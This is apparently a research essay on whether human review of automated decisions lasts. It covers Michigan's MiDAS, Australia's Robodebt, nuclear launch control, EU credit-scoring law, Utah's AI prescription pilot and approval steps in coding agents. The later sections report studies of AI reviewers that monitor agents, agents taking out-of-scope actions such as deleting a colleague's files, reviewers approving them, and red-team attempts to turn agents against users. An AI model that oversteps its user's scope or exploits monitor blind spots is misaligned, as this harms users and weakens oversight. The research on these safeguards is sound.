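In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. The state wanted to work more efficiently, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024). The agency also laid off many of its staff.

Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* uses court documents and interviews with lawyers to describe how MiDAS worked. The system compared claimants' records with employers' and flagged possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the agency's website, which people no longer receiving benefits had little reason to check. The claimant had ten days to answer before a letter arrived alleging fraud, and another 30 days to appeal before the system began taking money from wages and tax refunds.

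Harmless differences between records could lead to an accusation. Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but the employer reported what she had earned each week. If she earned $100 one week and $300 the next, she would report $200 each week. Neither week would match the employer's records, but a clerk could have seen that the two-week totals did. She needed a year and a half to clear her name.

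The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had decided these reviewed cases alone. The state then began reviewing 28,000 others, which computers and staff had handled together, according to the AI Incident Database.

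The University of Michigan puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. The first review accounts for only about 21,000 of them, so many of the other false accusations probably came from cases in which staff had taken part. The two figures come from different counts and may not match exactly, but they suggest that having staff take part was far from enough to prevent false accusations.

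In August 2015, the agency stopped letting MiDAS operate without human intervention. Government Technology, citing records, reported that officials should have known more than a year earlier about a fault that kept the system from getting all the information it needed. A spokesperson later told The Guardian that employees now reviewed and issued every determination (*Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*). A new state law also barred the agency from finding fraud without human verification.

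Compensation took much longer. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state, which agreed to a $20 million settlement. Claimants had waited nearly nine years by the time they were due to receive the money.

### Average incomes in Australia

Each year, computers at Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, found about 300,000 differences between the income people had reported and the income in tax records. Staff could investigate only about 20,000 of the riskiest cases, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017). The government expected its new system, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17 and save more than A$1 billion over several years.

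Most of the extra capacity came from no longer looking for evidence. Previously, an officer asked for payslips and, if necessary, wrote to the employer. The officer could estimate fortnightly earnings from an annual total only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures, according to Meers, Durvasula and colleagues in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. Under the new system, people were asked to find the figures themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held six years earlier. If they did not, the system used an average.

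Averaging income could create false debts because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Suppose a café employs a casual worker all year, paying A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half and offering no shifts in the second half, when the worker claims benefits. The yearly average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, it calculates a debt of A$6,500, although the worker reported everything correctly.

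Staff applied this method by hand to about 100,000 cases from July 2015, before the government fully automated the process in September 2016. Putting a person back in charge of each calculation would therefore not have been enough to protect people. The old review had protected them by requiring an officer to look for their real earnings.

In about 20 percent of the new system's cases, the person owed nothing. Critics called this the error rate, but Glenn objected that the manual process had produced a similar figure. The 20 percent figure also left out false debts like the café worker's. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it made each decision. The later royal commission disagreed. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to an overview published by Australia's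 financial regulator, APRA (2024). The commission also criticised the Ombudsman's office, as barnoldlaw (2023) notes in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

Tribunals had been rejecting debts based on averaged income for years, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision settled only one person's debt. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful, and it stopped raising debts based on averages alone. By then, it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

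In 2020 the government cancelled all debts based on averages, and the prime minister apologised. It agreed to refund about A$720 million and settled a class action for a further A$112 million. In July 2023 the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### Why did review return only for benefits?

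Human review could have prevented most of the harm in the benefit cases, because an officer with the right payroll records could have seen that many of the alleged frauds and debts did not exist. It would have been much less useful at Knight. The 212 customer orders had nothing wrong with them, so reviewing them would not have helped. A reviewer would have had to examine the trades the router made from them, which averaged about 1,500 a second.

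Delay also harms a benefits agency much less than it harms a broker. A broker that waited for a person to approve each order would soon lose customers to faster firms, but people in Michigan could not claim unemployment benefits from a rival agency. An agency can usually wait another month before making an accusation about last year's wages. But restoring review limits how many cases an agency can check. If Centrelink can investigate only 20,000 cases a year, it will miss some genuine overpayments.

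The two agencies had less reason than Knight to correct their mistakes. Knight lost its own money and knew within the hour that something was wrong. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started. A false accusation brought in money until somebody forced the state to return it, so most of the pressure to restore review had to come from claimants, lawyers, journalists and politicians. That helps explain why restoring review took years, whereas YouTube began bringing back human moderators within six months.

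Claimants also had stronger legal grounds than investors to demand a change. A government needs a lawful basis for taking somebody's money, and a court can find that it has none. Investors have no general right to have a person approve their trades, and the market access rule requires checks that people are too slow to perform. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades of the flash crash on the same day, which left fewer victims with a reason to sue. Michigan and Australia could refund money years later, but people had gone without it in the meantime.

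## Which decisions have stayed with people?

People still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and doctors still make most medical decisions. European law also restricts the decisions that software can make about individuals on its own. Of these, nuclear launch is the clearest exception to the drift toward autonomy. In lending and medicine, software already makes some decisions without a person, and governments have begun to make this easier.

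Three fields are a very small sample, and a biased one, because a famous restriction that lasted is easier to find than an obscure one that lapsed. They can help explain why some decisions stay with people, but they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement is one sentence long and does not define human control.

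Congress adopted a similar policy the following month, in section 1638 of the defence law for 2025. According to the wording quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that principle, as in any advisory deployment, nothing happens unless a person acts. But AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* records the section's heading as "Sense of Congress", a form that usually expresses an opinion without creating an enforceable duty.

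Congress may pass a firmer rule. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence law for 2027 that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. The law was apparently not final by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) compared the committee's draft with the version the full House had passed.

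The committee treated other weapons very differently. Its draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Commanders and operators would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Pentagon policy already uses without clearly defining it. They would also have to be able to intervene or shut a system down, so a weapon could act unless somebody stopped it. One practical difference is that defending a ship against a swarm of drones could require hundreds of decisions in a few minutes.

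The people who would decide on a nuclear launch also depend heavily on computers. If satellites detected an attack, software would process their data, officers would assess the warning, and a president would choose among plans the military had prepared. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which might leave the president ten minutes or less to decide.

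AI is likely to enter nuclear decision-making at the beginning, in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. Encode, a campaign group, helped draft the policy in section 1638, and its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* confirms that the policy allows AI in early warning and communications. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that leaders under pressure may be given a list of responses generated by an algorithm and trust it over their own judgment. It adds that countries have not agreed on what keeping a "human in the loop" means or how to enforce it.

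A false alarm in 1983 illustrates what people contribute before the final decision. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would involve many more, and ground radar had found nothing, so he reported the warning as false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. Petrov's job was to check the warning, and he had no authority to launch anything. A rule that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons would allow a government to automate his job.

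The Soviet Union also considered automating retaliation. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was meant to ensure a counterattack if a first strike killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, the leadership rejected a fully automatic version, and a small crew in a bunker had to send the final launch command. This is good evidence against the idea that military rivals always remove people from launch decisions, although much about the system remains secret.

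### When a credit score is the decision

Lenders make far more decisions than nuclear commanders, and each matters much less. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), an Austrian labour organisation, explains that this amounts to a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented.

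The word "solely" seems to leave the same loophole as the options exchanges' keystroke rules, because a bank could have a clerk confirm every refusal and then argue that a person had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders.

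A bank refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

Article 22 applies to a decision about an individual that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the dispute over SCHUFA was about whether a score could itself count as a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was the kind of decision Article 22 covers.

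In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's description of the facts, which said that the bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. The score had therefore largely determined the outcome before anyone at the bank acted.

The judges also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its calculation. The bank would have to answer for the refusal, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as a decision put the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which had the information.

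Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply for loans, and a bank's staff refuse 980 of them. On the Court's reasoning, the scores probably determined the outcomes, even if a person signed every letter. If the staff instead examined each applicant's income and rent and lent to 300, the scores would look much more like advice. The Court set no percentage, however, and the staff who refused 980 people might have agreed with the scores after careful work. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement did not help because the banks followed the scores almost every time.

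The judgment made the rule harder to evade but did not return every loan decision to a person. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions still apply, so a lender that relies on consent or contractual necessity may let software decide, as long as an applicant can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. Most applicants may never ask, so people review decisions only by exception.

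### Britain and the EU loosen their rules

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, and later replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A clerk who approves every refusal without reading it should therefore not count as meaningful involvement. The test resembles the Court's reasoning in the SCHUFA case, but the consequences are now milder when a decision is found to be solely automated.

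The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban with a general permission subject to safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Companies must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them contest the result and have a human intervene. Mondaq's *UK data reform becomes reality* explains that stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. The government may still define "meaningful" more precisely, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, so much depends on rules it has not yet written.

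The European Commission proposed a similar change in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital law. It would replace Article 22's ban and exceptions with a list of when automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a company can rely on contractual necessity to automate a decision even if a person could have made it. Without that clarification, a lender might not be able to show that automation is strictly necessary, because it could hire a clerk to make the decision.

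EU governments apparently removed the change from an early draft of their common position, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. They finalized that position on 21 October 2026 and must now negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until those negotiations produce a law, the existing Article 22 applies.

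The EU has postponed another protection, the AI Act's requirement that companies design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, including by overriding or stopping them. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used in areas such as employment and credit assessment. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI inside products such as medical devices will apply in 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated this amendment from the rest of the package so that it would pass before the deadline.

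The duties have only been delayed, and companies may prepare for the later date. But they can build and sell these systems for another 16 months without meeting the duties, and may then find it expensive to add a human step to a service that customers expect to be instant.

### Which medical decisions move first?

Most medical AI advises a clinician. An early exception was IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018 to look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year. No clinician has to interpret the images. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on chest X-rays by itself, but only when highly confident they are normal.

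In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which AI would renew prescriptions. The system, from Doctronic, covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026) reports that doctors would review its output for the first 250 patients. *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the trial excludes high-risk medicines and that the software passes uncertain cases to clinicians.

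Utah had to suspend some of its own rules before Doctronic's AI could handle prescriptions. The state promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if Doctronic kept to a contract with safety and privacy terms. State and federal laws technically do not let AI handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah removed a human step by explicit decision rather than gradual drift.

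Doctors were still reviewing the results when Doctronic reported on the first five months of its AI prescription refill pilot in Utah. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Doctors therefore disagreed with six or seven recommended renewals per 100 requests. Unless they were usually wrong in those cases, their review was useful. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has started an independent review.

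A trial of 250 patients can reveal common mistakes, but it may easily miss rare ones. If one renewal in a thousand would seriously harm a patient, there is a 78 percent chance (0.999²⁵⁰) that 250 renewals will include no such case. Reviewers also need enough information to recognise a mistake. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the trial should require access to patients' health records, and compared such access with the information available for ordinary renewals. Utah's medical board wants the state to stop the trial, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).

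These examples suggest that software first takes over frequent, narrow decisions where it can pass difficult cases to a person. In a prescription renewal, a doctor has already chosen the drug, and guidelines cover most of the remaining decisions. A shortage of doctors strengthens the case for automating renewals, because a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment is also at risk. Starting a new treatment usually requires a wider judgement about what is wrong and what the patient wants.

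### What helps a human decision last?

The cases suggest five conditions that help keep decisions with people. The table compares them for nuclear launch, consumer loans in the EU and prescription renewals in Utah.

| Condition | Nuclear launch | Consumer loans | Prescription renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few decisions | Yes | No | No |
| People have time to decide | Only minutes | Usually | Usually |
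| One error can be catastrophic | Yes | No | Rarely, for the patient |
| A named person is answerable | Yes, a national leader | Usually only the company | Normally a doctor, but less clearly in the trial |
| Rivals gain little by automating | Mostly | No | No |
| Who decides now | A person | Often software, with a right to human review | Doctors at first, with software due to take over |

These conditions affect whether review is worth its cost. When decisions are rare, even an elaborate check is affordable. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so governments can keep people on duty for this decision at little cost compared with the rest of their nuclear forces. But decisions don't have to be rare for people to keep making them. Michigan's benefits agency returned fraud findings to its employees after the automated system failed badly, even though there were tens of thousands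 of findings.

Time pressure has less effect on whether people keep a decision than stock trading might suggest. A president may have only minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, yet no nuclear power is known to have given that decision to software. Missile submarines help because they can survive an attack and retaliate later, so a leader can wait without losing the ability to respond. The Arms Control Association recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give people more time. Prescription renewals can often wait a day, but Utah is automating them anyway. Human review costs money even when there is enough time for it.

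The size of a possible loss matters most when the whole loss depends on one decision. Knight Capital's losses came from millions of trades, each of which would have been too small to justify a person's attention. A nuclear launch is a single order with enormous consequences, so checking that order could prevent the whole loss.

The evidence that personal responsibility keeps decisions with people is weaker. A president who ordered a mistaken launch would be answerable in theory, but there might be no functioning court or electorate left to hold them accountable. Utah is better evidence, because the state had to waive professional conduct rules before software could replace the doctor. Such rules can evidently slow automation, but a government that wants the savings can waive them.

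Lenders and prescription services face competitive pressure to answer quickly. A nuclear power might also see an advantage in faster retaliation, as Soviet planners did. But if a country removed the human check and launched by mistake, it would suffer much of the harm itself, because the response would probably destroy it. A lender that wrongly refuses a customer, by contrast, loses only some profit.

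Nuclear launch meets most of the conditions, so it is impossible to tell from this case which matters most. The list of conditions also leaves out whether the person has independent grounds for refusing. Petrov could check the warning against radar and his own knowledge. A leader who got the warning, its interpretation and the possible responses from the same AI system would have much less to check the warning against.

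## Are AI agents' approval steps going the same way?

Approval steps for coding agents are largely going the same way. These AI systems write and run software for a user, and they commonly asked permission before any action that might do harm. By late 2026, several leading products could let another AI model give most of those approvals, and at least two did so by default. The best-documented case is Claude Code. Its maker, the AI company Anthropic, has published figures on how people used the approval step and has tested whether they would notice a dangerous request.

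### How Claude Code stopped asking

Someone using Claude Code describes a task, such as repairing an online shop's checkout page, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or needs help. Because a command can delete work or send private data elsewhere, the agent originally asked for approval before every command and file change, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains. Under that default, Claude Code was formally an advisory system.

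Each approval request took only a moment, but a long task could produce many. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that one instruction set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Not all of these actions needed approval, but a user who went to lunch might come back to find that the agent had stopped at the first request.

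Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval, which users can select with the "dangerously skip permissions" option.

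Some users who turned on automatic approval regretted it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and in 80 of them the user had enabled it. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information, for instance by naming a script without showing what it would do. Because all the reports describe problems, they don't show how often automatic approval does harm.

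In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure. The agent can read files and make edits inside the project without review, and the user can inspect and undo those edits later. The classifier checks most other actions against the user's instructions and a list of more than twenty kinds of forbidden action, such as deleting stored data in bulk. It makes a quick, cautious judgement first, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for approval. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. The agent turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so auto mode is a form of exception review.

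At first, users had to turn auto mode on. Anthropic opened it to everyone on 10 July and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans on 14 August, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that day. Like the New York Stock Exchange's Hybrid Market, this changed what happened when people made no choice. Customers who had already picked a different default kept it, though some got a message asking if they wanted to switch.

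Auto mode has since become the default more widely. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan, including those for large companies. Sessions still start with manual approval for organisations whose accounts are configured for US health-privacy law, and any administrator can turn auto mode off. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its individual and Team plans.

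### Why automatic approval and interruptions both rose

Before auto mode existed, experienced users were already giving Claude Code more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for those with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

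Both figures can rise because users who turn off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had changed how they supervised the agent and had not necessarily stopped supervising it.

That may be right, but total supervision could still have fallen. A new user might stop the agent in 15 turns out of 100, refusing a request in ten and interrupting in five. A year later, with approval requests turned off, the same user might interrupt in nine. Interruptions would have nearly doubled, but the total number of times the user stepped in would have fallen from 15 to nine.

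Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, users gave missing technical information or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The study compared newer users with long-standing ones, and people who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it. Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test the results before releasing them.

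### What were people catching?

By August, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic paid for a test with planted errors to find out whether people would notice a dangerous command.

A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. The table is calculated from the totals Anthropic reported.

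| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

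Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people who keep seeing requests stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity, another AI company, also considers it a core vulnerability. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may never have planned to read them.

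The testers also had less reason to read carefully than most developers do. Because they were not working on their own projects, they had nothing to lose and knew less about what each command would affect. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers can leave it running for hours. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more proposed code changes, although the busiest teams may have been the most likely to adopt it. Still, developers would have to be more than six times as good as these testers to match the classifier, a gap that is hard to dismiss as bias.

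However, the experiment measured only one kind of mistake, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's March figures suggest that this one did not block everything, since an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. But that version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

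Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode. If they kept manual approval for riskier jobs, those sessions would contain more harm even if both checks worked equally well.

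Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 percent of its requests for single permissions. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Plans come up less often than commands and concern something the user has views about. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer another design, so the 39 percent figure does not show how many dangerous plans they would catch.

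### Codex and the limits of a request

OpenAI's Codex agent has a similar automatic reviewer. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code, an agent that uses Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers gave each agent 128 routine jobs, such as cancelling tasks on a server or deleting old files, and recorded which actions its reviewer approved. They counted an action as out of scope if it affected anything that the job's answer key did not allow the agent to change.

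| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved once the request stated its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) | 8% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) | 20% |

Codex's reviewer let more actions through and obstructed its agent less. The table doesn't rank the reviewers fairly, because each judged only its own agent's actions and the numbers are small. When Yang and colleagues repeated the check on Claude Code's 24 out-of-scope actions, its reviewer approved 10 in one run and 16 in another.

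These results are far worse than the 89 percent in Anthropic's experiment because the danger was much less obvious. In one job, a user asked the agent to delete old files connected with certain tickets, but did not say to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A more capable reviewer would lack this information too, and when Yang and colleagues gave Codex's reviewer a stronger model, it approved 82 of the 84 actions instead of 77.

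The user would have known whose files to delete, so human approval could help in a way that the tester experiment did not measure. But Yang and colleagues did not test people, and someone who approves 97 percent of requests might overlook a colleague's name in a command. Stating the limits at the start worked much better. When the researchers added them to the requests and reran all the jobs, they found no out-of-scope actions by any of the three agents.

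An agent could also ask about the limits before it starts. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic called such pauses an important kind of oversight. But according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. The change of default may therefore have weakened a second human check as well as replacing the first.

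Anthropic also commissioned a comparison with Codex, in which the company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to turn the agents against their users. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while about 6 percent succeeded against Codex with automatic review. The Claude models also resisted almost every attempt without auto mode, so most of the difference probably comes from the models themselves. The Codex results are better evidence that automatic review helps, since 19 percent of attempts succeeded without it. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

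Cursor, another coding product, now uses automatic review by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7 percent of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Like Anthropic, they argue that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them.

### A lost safeguard or a better check?

One reading of these changes is that people lost a safeguard because of bad design. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human approval only helps if people can see for themselves what the agent is doing, and that current products make this hard. On this view, the companies sent users a stream of cryptic requests until users stopped reading them, then cited that inattention as a reason to automate. Anthropic's experiment compared the classifier with people using that flawed design, and did not test how well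 people would do with five clearly explained requests a day.

Some research supports asking for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and calculates that sending them every risky action can be less safe than sending them fewer, but it does not test this with people. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting agents take low-risk actions without approval, requiring approval for risky ones and making mistakes easier to undo.

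The other reading is that the safeguard was already mostly gone. If typical users catch about one dangerous command in seven, a classifier that catches eight in nine makes them safer. The gain is larger for the many users who wrote broad rules to avoid approval requests, because auto mode ignores those rules and checks the commands.

The evidence favours this second reading for obviously dangerous commands in everyday coding, but it is weaker for people who did read the requests. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The new default applies to all users, so a careful user who relied on the old one has to notice the change and switch back.

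In its February study, Anthropic advised governments against requiring human approval of every action, because it expected this to cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The later experiment supports that advice if approval means clicking through dozens of commands, but it provides little evidence about a law that would require approval only for a few serious decisions.

### Agents that spend money

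There is much less evidence from other fields. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in the part of the February study that covered other companies' products, while finance and online shopping made up only a few percent each. The best recent evidence on agents that make payments comes from an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

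In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance to a trip. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money.

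| | Approved every action | AI review first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved the $12 insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved a $25 airport lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

In the third group, 31 of 35 people wanted the assistant to ask before it spent money. Most of those people then approved each of the two purchases they had not requested. The AI reviewer did not approve any of the seven unrequested actions by itself, so a person approved every one that went ahead in the second group.

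An approval was not always a mistake, since someone who sees the price of travel insurance may decide to buy it. No real money was at stake. Yan also recruited extra participants later for only the third group, so the comparison was not fully random. The whole session took about 11 minutes, so a long stream of requests cannot explain these approvals. The people who reviewed every action still blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers did. They saw only 18 requests, each in plain language with the cost shown, and the actions were also much easier to understand than a dangerous computer command.

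## Would the first transformative AI systems stay advisory?

The first transformative AI systems would probably not stay advisory in most of their work if each developer could decide for itself, though people would be more likely to keep making a few rare and very serious decisions. Nobody has yet tried to confine such a system to advice, so any forecast depends partly on arguments about how capable AI works and partly on how closely its main uses resemble historical cases such as stock trading and fraud screening.

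### Do agents earn more or learn more?

Gwern gives an economic reason and a technical reason for expecting agents to beat tools, and either could be right without the other.

Companies have an economic reason to build systems that act rather than advise, because customers want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would usually be happy not to drive. As software gets faster, the person who approves its actions becomes the slowest step, so a company may profit from removing that person even if the decisions get worse. Suppose each decision earns $10 and each error costs $50. An agent that makes 100 decisions a day and gets 5 percent wrong earns $750 a day. An adviser whose user has time for only 20 decisions a day, with 1 percent wrong, earns $190.

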